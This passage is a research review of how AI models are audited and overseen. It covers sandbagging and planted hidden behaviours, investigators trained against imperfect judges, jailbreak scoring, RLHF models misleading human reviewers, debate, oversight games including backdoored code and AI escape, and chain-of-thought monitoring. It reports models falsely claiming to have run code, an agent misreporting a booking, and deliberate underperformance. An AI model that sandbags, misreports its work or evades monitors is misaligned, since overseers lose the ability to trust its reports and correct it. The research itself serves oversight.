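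But natural flaws might also be easier to find. Developers of a sandbagging game can train a model to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might have to plan this in its written reasoning, where an overseer could read it. The Institute's researchers also consider the opposite possibility, that such a model might adapt and resist attempts to expose it.

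Without a known answer, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or the audit failed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models in four ways because nobody knows which of them best resembles future models, and they advise against trusting a tool that works on models trained in only one of those ways. Even with planted flaws, the answer key is incomplete. Llama already had some quirks before the team trained it, and an investigator that reports one of those instead of the planted quirk loses the game.

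Anthropic also used its automated auditors on Claude 4 before release, and they found notable behaviors that nobody had planted, including what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that the auditors can find natural behaviors, but it doesn't show what share of those behaviors they find.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that has worked on both kinds of behavior. The researchers train a model on examples of a suspected behavior, but allow only a small part of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form learns it more readily than one that does not. They distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model this way, using examples that were related to the hidden behavior but did not match it exactly.

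They then tested two behaviors that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Both models learned their own behavior more readily than unrelated ones. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of their level under full training, while lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs each reached 0%.

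With this method, the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behavior, which removes one of the hardest parts of elicitation. But the auditor needs examples of the behavior, and so must already have a hypothesis. Other researchers had discovered both natural behaviors before Kane and colleagues tested for them. The team also hasn't measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm, and the auditor can't tell from a positive result when the behavior appears.

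METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem when it investigated a real hack in 2026, known as the Hugging Face incident. The swarm of AI agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, which included their private reasoning. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyze this material and was left doubting whether its AI helpers had described the other agents' actions accurately.

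Nobody had planted this behavior or had to provoke it, so most of the difficulty was in reading and combining the evidence. But METR knew from the start that something had gone wrong. An auditor testing a model before release doesn't know this, and may have no incriminating transcripts to read unless they first find a situation where the model misbehaves.

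## What happens when search is optimized against an imperfect judge

Most investigators in auditing games follow written instructions and do not learn from their results. Researchers can also train an investigator, using a judge's scores as the reward. This makes the search much stronger, but the investigator learns to find whatever the judge will accept, including what the judge accepts by mistake.

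### How researchers train an investigator

In each round, the investigator writes a prompt and a judge model scores the target's answer against a written description of a behavior. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Li and colleagues, in their work on investigator agents, set out to maximize an objective that amounts to

*J* = E[log *V*(*a* | *c*, *y*)] + *β*₁ · diversity − *β*₂ · oddness

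Here *c* is a question about the target's response *y*, such as whether it supports a certain false belief, and *a* is the answer that counts as success. *V* is the probability the judge gives to that answer, and E is the average over many behaviors and prompts. Because of the logarithm, raising *V* from 1% to 10% adds as much to the score as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the investigator gets credit for near misses. Diversity measures how varied the investigator's prompts are (their entropy). Oddness measures how improbable the prompts are as ordinary text under the target model, and the two *β*s set how much each term matters.

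The oddness term is there because earlier search methods often produced gibberish. Starting from a model that already writes normal text also helps prevent this. Diversity matters because some investigators learned to tell the target what to output, which succeeds but gives little evidence of how the target behaves by itself. Li and colleagues therefore ran several rounds, each of which penalized the strategies found in earlier ones.

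Before this, they ran the target on ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. For behaviors defined by a written question, they then trained one model to write responses that the judge scored highly and another to find prompts that made the target produce those responses. When they instead searched directly for high-scoring prompts, the investigator did no better than after its initial training.

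Li and colleagues counted only the best of 25 prompts for each case. The investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in one test, on 85% of 3,600 attempts to make the target endorse a common misconception, and on 81% of 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behavior from a psychiatric manual. Initial training alone reached 82% and 76% on the last two, so rewarding high scores added only a few points. On harmful requests, rewarding high scores raised success from 42% to at least 98%.

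Some of these successes are debatable. One involved the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator's prompt read like first-person fiction, and the target continued the story. The response fits the written criterion, but many people would call it storytelling. The judge and the target were also both Llama 3.1 8B in these tests, so the judge may have shared the target's blind spots.

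Several of the same researchers work at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* in June 2025. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it trained investigators to write realistic prompts in everyday language and tried them on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Realism is a stricter requirement than fluency, because a grammatical prompt can still describe a situation no real user would be in.

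Rare behaviors are also hard to search for, because a prompt that brings out a behavior only once in thousands of responses will usually earn the same reward as a useless one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes using a separate "proposal model" to get a smoother reward, which the lab calls the propensity bound. The general idea is that the proposal model writes examples of the behavior, and the investigator learns from the probability the target model assigns to them. The behavior as a whole is at least as probable as any set of examples of it, so this gives a lower bound. But if a model decides what counts as an example, its errors carry over into the bound.

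An investigator can also cheat by changing the task. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator to rewrite safety tests for AI agents, and based part of its reward on whether the rewritten test kept the original harmful purpose. Another model judged this, so the investigator had a second judge whose mistakes it could exploit.

### How judge errors become reported successes

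Suppose a share *s* of an investigator's attempts truly bring out the behavior. The judge accepts a share *t* of these true successes and a share *φ* of the failures. The reported success rate then has the same form as the earlier formula for the catch rate:

*R* = *s*·*t* + (1 − *s*)·*φ*

If *s* is 0.10, *t* is 0.9 and *φ* is 0.2, then *R* is 0.09 + 0.18, or 27%. The investigator appears to succeed almost three times as often as it actually does, and two thirds of the reported hits are false.

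Solving for the true rate gives *s* = (*R* − *φ*)/(*t* − *φ*), which recovers the 10%. To use this, the researchers need human labels for a random sample of outputs, including some that the judge rejected. They also need a fairly precise estimate of *φ*, because if *φ* were really 0.25, the same 27% would mean a true rate of only 3%. If *t* and *φ* are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about *s*.

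*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In its example, both systems misbehave in half of all attempts and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported misbehavior rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that, on the first system, the judge reports misbehavior in 76% of the attempts where it occurred and 16% of those where it didn't. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%.

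When misbehavior is rare, false alarms outnumber real catches, so the reported rate can also hide an improvement. If a developer cuts the true rate in the first example from 10% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 27% to 21%.

Training against the judge makes this worse because *φ* changes. An investigator that earns the same reward for a real success and for fooling the judge will do more of whichever is easier. If training leaves *s* at 0.10 but raises *φ* from 0.2 to 0.5, the reported rate doubles to 54%. A researcher who corrected that rate using the old *φ* would conclude that the investigator succeeded 49% of the time.

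Picking the highest-scoring attempts has a similar effect without any training. An output can score high because it is very bad or because the judge greatly overrated how bad it is, so overrated outputs are overrepresented at the top of a large batch. False alarms also add up over repeated attempts, as they do over repeated checks of a harmless model. Li and colleagues did not correct their best-of-25 success rates for this.

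The number of attempts affects an attack's score even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method produced 392 outputs per request and was counted as successful if any of them was a hit, while the second produced only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would produce at least one hit in 392 tries 98% of the time.

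The opposite error happens when the auditor model refuses to run a test, which makes the target look safer than it is. In one comparison in *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), an auditor without special training refused in all ten cases. An audit should therefore count the auditor's refusals separately from the target's.

### Judges that do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to measure the problem. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge model picked out the outputs it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. They judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts, but its other figures fit this reading.) The standard was lenient, since people counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

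The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average these judges did only slightly better than guessing. A stricter or more lenient threshold would not have fixed this. For outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

These errors changed which attack looked best. An attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. The researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's hits that people confirmed. In the invented example above, this would turn 27% into 9%, slightly below the true 10% because the correction doesn't add back the successes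 that the judge rejected.

They also tracked several attacks over time. The attacks kept searching for better prompts, but people did not consistently rate the later outputs as more harmful than the early ones.

Other studies have found judges much more reliable. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) cites 2023 research in which language models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. The best judge in *RH-Detect* and the agent that scored transcripts in the saboteur audit also did well.

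Much of the difference comes from which outputs the judges saw. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they saw only outputs that another judge had already judged harmful. Suppose a target produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that any judge can recognize. If the judge is right about only 55% of the other 1,000, it is still right about 95.5% of all outputs. It would seem excellent in a study that sampled outputs at random, but it is nearly useless on the difficult outputs, which are mostly what an optimized search sends it.

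The researchers give three related reasons why earlier tests looked better. Attacks can distort a model's writing, judges may see outputs from models whose style is new to them, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than others. The judges were also fairly old (one was a fine-tuned Llama 2), and a strong model from late 2026 might do much better on the same outputs. It would still need testing on outputs that a search had selected to fool it, because its accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how it would do on those.

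### Panels, learned rubrics and human checks

One remedy is to require several judges to agree. If three judges each accept 90% of true successes and 20% of failures, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 73% of true successes but only 0.8% of failures. If 10% of cases are true successes, the share of accepted cases that are failures falls from two thirds with one judge to 9% with three.

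Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each of four judges on the outputs that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the four had an accuracy between 17% and 30% on these outputs. If their errors had been independent, it should have stayed near 50%. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, and for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

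Khandelwal tested a panel of three judges, with a fourth model to break ties. The search started from 45 prompts about reasoning, following instructions and using tools, and revised each one for up to five rounds, until the panel confirmed that the target had failed. All 45 ended in a confirmed failure. Pairs of judges agreed 80 to 87% of the time, but at least 90% of verdicts were "fail", and two judges who voted "fail" that often at random would agree about 87% of the time.

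The judges disagreed mostly about instructions. They split on a third of those cases, on 13% of the tool cases and on none of the reasoning cases. One prompt asked for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs, which two judges failed and one passed. A panel can flag unclear cases like this one for a person to review. Khandelwal wrote the standards for correct answers and no one else checked them, so the study doesn't establish how often the judges were right.

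Another remedy is to learn the scoring rules from cases with known outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* for a judge that decides whether a customer service agent completed its task. Without changing the judge model, they showed a language model the judge's mistakes with the true outcomes, asked it to revise the judge's written rules, and kept the revisions that worked best on separate cases.

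The judge wrongly passed nine of 52 new failed runs when it used ordinary rules and six when it used the learned ones. In one of the three extra failures it caught, the booking system had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. The evidence was in the transcript under both sets of rules, so this was a small gain in judgment.

The judge was still poor. It recognized only two of the ten successful runs with either set of rules, and the gain in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a shopping task, the number of failed runs wrongly passed fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The researchers also did not train an agent to satisfy the new rules, so the study does not show whether the rules would still work if an agent searched for loopholes.

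Transluce's later work comes closer to testing that. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) treated finding prompts and judging the responses as separate problems. They searched six open models for strange or harmful behavior, using a judge that answered a list of yes-or-no questions. The search often found gaps in these questions. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

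In each round, a person labelled outputs that the search had found under the current rules. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language model revised the rules, and the team repeated this until the judge and the person consistently agreed. Because the search had selected these outputs, the process tested the judge on the cases most likely to fool it. The resulting catalog has more than 1,300 patterns of behavior. The team resampled the target's responses to estimate how often each pattern occurs, and some appear in only about 1% of responses. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how many false hits remain.

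People can also check every hit before counting it. In the example with a 27% reported rate, a reviewer would read 27 of every 100 outputs, throw out 18 and keep nine. The one true success that the judge rejected would still be missed. Checking every hit is practical when there are few, but a search that makes thousands of attempts per request can produce more hits than anyone has time to read.

### Training against human approval

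The imperfect judge can also be a human reviewer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually with a reward model that predicts their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers about QuALITY stories or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at either task, but people's false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted wrong answers, was 24.1% higher on the stories and 18.3% higher on the programs.

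Many researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later argued that much of the result came from flaws in the setup. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, usually too few to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. A model trained under these conditions can only guess an answer and argue for it persuasively.

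The critics reran one version of the story experiment with a newer model and gave the full stories to both that model and the reward model. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they would be surprised if similar problems explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that people with little time can't check long documents either, so withholding the story from the reward model was realistic.

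The rerun suggests that some of what looked like bad judgment was missing evidence, since a reward model without the story can't distinguish true claims from invented ones. But the critics also gave the stories to the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's access. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

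## Do the two skills improve at the same rate?

To answer this, researchers would have to test each of several sizes or generations of a model twice on the same tasks, once looking for evidence while the judge stays the same, and once judging while the evidence stays the same. They would also need to choose the target carefully, because a better model should do better at both skills against a fixed target, but in practice targets improve too, so an overseer can get better at both and still fall behind. The closest existing studies vary only the model that looks for evidence or only the judge, or vary both without scoring them separately.

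### How the bottleneck can move

Suppose judgment never improves, so *j* stays at 0.60 and *f* at 0.05, while the odds of finding decisive evidence double each generation. These rates are invented, and the catch rate follows from the earlier formula.

| Generation | Odds of finding evidence | *e* | Catch rate | Value of one more point of *e* | Value of one more point of *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
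| 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the first three generations, better elicitation helps more than better judgment. After the third doubling, judgment is the bottleneck. Two more doublings would raise *e* to 0.89 but the catch rate only to 0.54, and no amount of searching could raise the catch rate above 0.60.

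### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

Saunders and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to compare such skills across model sizes. They trained five models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize summaries of this kind. They then measured three abilities:

- **Producing an answer:** the average quality of a single summary.
- **Telling good answers from bad:** the model writes two summaries, and its own estimate of which is less likely to be flawed decides which one to keep.
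- **Stating a flaw that a human can confirm:** the model criticizes both summaries, a person rates how serious each valid criticism is, and the summary with the less serious flaw is kept.

All three scores are on the same scale, the quality of the summary that survives, so the researchers could subtract one from another. The most useful gap for oversight is between the second ability, where the model judges for itself, and the third, where it finds evidence for someone else to judge. If that gap is large, the model can tell that an answer is bad but can't show a person why.

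On summaries, using the models' own verdicts to pick answers gave better results than using their criticisms, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On four artificial tasks with known answers, verdicts did better than criticisms on logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension. As model size increased, the difference seemed to shift in favor of criticisms on most of these tasks, but in favor of verdicts on reading comprehension. So even within one study, how fast one skill improved relative to the other varied by task.

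The comparison measures both abilities imperfectly. A model might guess from the writing style that a summary is poor, without noticing any flaw it could describe. A person also improves the model's set of criticisms by discarding the invalid ones.

Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which people found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. But larger models also gave helpful criticisms of their own flawed summaries more often, so criticism was improving faster than the flaws were becoming harder to find. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. Their training data contained more criticisms of the larger models' work, and a summary counted as perfect if its flaws were too subtle for the human labelers to notice.

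Criticisms from a model also helped people find flaws that writers had deliberately hidden in some summaries. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time when they could see up to eight criticisms. The share of their reported flaws that the writer considered valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it). The labelers' main difficulty was finding flaws, partly because their instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed.

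Later work shows that models have clearly become much better at judging answers. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 answers to questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and asked models to analyze each answer and say whether it was correct. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and models had particular trouble with their own answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models were 91 to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers on a standard benchmark. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't give a rate of improvement.

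### Stronger debaters, same judge

Debate experiments can show what happens when only the evidence-finders improve. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models, ranked them in a tournament by how often they persuaded the judge, and then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Since the judge stayed the same, the gain must have come from what the debaters gave it. Stronger debaters used more and longer word-for-word quotes from the story and invented fewer quotes.

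By contrast, when consultants, who have no opponent, became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the extra skill helped them more when they were defending the wrong answer. Searching harder for persuasive material therefore helps an overseer only if someone is searching just as hard for the other side.

Khan and colleagues also tried to improve the judge by taking the majority of three verdicts. This raised accuracy in debates by 4 percentage points, removing about a fifth of the errors, but lowered accuracy in consultancies by up to half a point. These results fit the formula, in which better judgment helps little when decisive evidence is scarce. However, voting corrects only random slips, not mistakes the judge makes every time.

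Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect in their 2024 study. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when it couldn't see the article, but made little difference when nothing was hidden. Picking the most persuasive of four drafts made a debater more likely to win without making the judge significantly more accurate. Judging ability roughly followed general capability, with Gemma 7B the worst judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro the best. Letting judges reason in writing before giving a verdict had no effect or made them worse. The researchers suspect that weak judges focused on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

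Human judgment may not keep up with one-sided persuasion either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims did worse relative to true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. This was uncommon, since participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was a model rather than a person. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

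### Scaling laws for four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure directly how oversight changes with capability. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to evade it. Every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating *E*<sub>G</sub> beats an opponent with rating *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

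*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it had mastered the game.

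| Game | Overseer's job | Overseer's rating as models improve | Opponent's rating as models improve | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly the killer | Rises, faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
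| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates from the fitted lines for an overseer that can work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every stage has to succeed. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. An overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent could not be relied on in any of the four games.

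A single rating for the overseer combines skill at finding evidence with skill at judging it. In Mafia, the innocent players question each other and then vote, so their rating reflects both. Showing finished discussions to a fixed set of judges would separate the two skills.

Debate and Backdoor Code come closer to testing judgment alone. In Debate, the debaters supply the arguments, and in Backdoor Code, the overseer can read the whole program, though it still has to notice the suspicious line. Overseers improved with general capability in Debate but hardly at all in Backdoor Code, so judgment may not have a single rate of improvement either. Opponents improved steeply in Backdoor Code because more capable models produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the overseer than those of less capable models, so the rise is less alarming than it looks.

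### More thinking and more questions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) comes closest to testing both skills on the same tasks. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The study used 13 evaluations to test how well a second model, the monitor, could predict facts about the first, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint.

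To vary judgment, the researchers had several monitors check the same target, GPT-5 Thinking. More capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that thought for longer. With another target, o4-mini, extra thinking improved the monitor's performance faster when it could read the target's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answer, so the value of better judgment again depended on the evidence.

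Asking the target follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", can give the monitor more evidence. Showing the monitor the reasoning that the target wrote in response generally helped, especially when the target had done little thinking the first time, and repeating the question helped more. Showing the monitor only the target's answer helped less, because the target disclosed more in its reasoning.

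Those questions were so simple that a weak overseer could probably have written them, but they also named the behavior of interest, so nobody had to form a hypothesis. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question. The study shows that judging improves with the monitor's capability, but it doesn't show how fast elicitation improves, because the researchers didn't compare weak and strong questioners.

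It does show that the target affects how much evidence there is to find. Targets that thought for longer were easier to monitor. At the same level of capability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, possibly because a larger model can do more of the work without writing it down. If developers move towards large models that write little, overseers could have less evidence to find even if their skills haven't changed.

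OpenAI has since added results from the full set of evaluations to the published safety reports for o3 and the thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These results could be used to track how much evidence each generation's outputs contain, as long as the monitor stays the same. If the monitor improves too, scores could rise because the outputs contain more evidence or because the monitor is better.

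### Investigators of different strength

Auditing games could supply the missing measurements for elicitation. The main AuditBench experiments used a single investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they don't measure how success changes with the investigator's capability. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and scoring system, so another team could run a series of stronger investigators against the same 56 targets. That team could then save what each investigator found and give it to the same judge, which would distinguish gains from finding better evidence from gains from interpreting it better.

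Li and colleagues' small investigator did somewhat worse than their large one. Both searched for a known target, so the difference may be larger in an open-ended audit.

*DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims in AI-assisted research, includes an experiment that comes close to swapping the two roles. Each of three agents checked the claims alone, then audited another agent by comparing that agent's findings with its own and deciding which was right. The verdicts after an audit were more accurate than the audited agent's original verdicts, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse.

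The paper concludes that the audits were limited by the available evidence rather than by the auditors' skill at deciding between findings. This is a reasonable reading, because the two versions of each pairing used the same two sets of findings and differed only in the judge. A stronger agent helped more by contributing new information than by giving the final verdict. But these agents were checking facts, and none was trying to mislead the auditor. The three agents may also have been too similar in judging ability for a difference to show.

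### When the judge and the target make the same mistakes

A judge can become more accurate in general without getting much better at catching a particular target's errors if the judge and the target tend to be wrong about the same things.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

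Hossain and colleagues measured how much current judges' errors overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation, the three provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

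The study compared judges with each other, not with a target, but its figures can show what might happen if one of these models were the target. Suppose the target chooses between two answers and is right 92% of the time. The table uses the study's average accuracies and correlations to compare a leading judge with a weaker, openly available one.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Error correlation with target | Target's mistakes caught | Target's correct answers flagged |
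|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
| Weaker open model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The leading judge is right 92% of the time but catches only 40% of the target's mistakes. If its errors were independent of the target's, it would catch 92%. The weaker judge catches more mistakes, but it also flags a third of the correct answers. The leading judge is still better after subtracting false alarms (*D* − *f* is 0.37, compared with 0.22). An overseer that has time to check every flag might still want to use both judges.

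Using different kinds of models reduces the overlap. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

Extra thinking time may not do much to correct mistakes that models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized models that score work against written rules. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors, even when they were set to think hard. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human scores. The human raters also disagreed with each other in some cases, so some of the errors may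 not have been the judge's fault.

Shared mistakes can hold back elicitation too. A critic that shares the target's mistaken belief will not question a claim based on it, so the judge will never get the evidence. Developers who test critics and judges only on ordinary benchmarks could miss both problems. A better test would use mistakes the target actually made, and record separately how often the critic finds them and how often the judge accepts a correct criticism.
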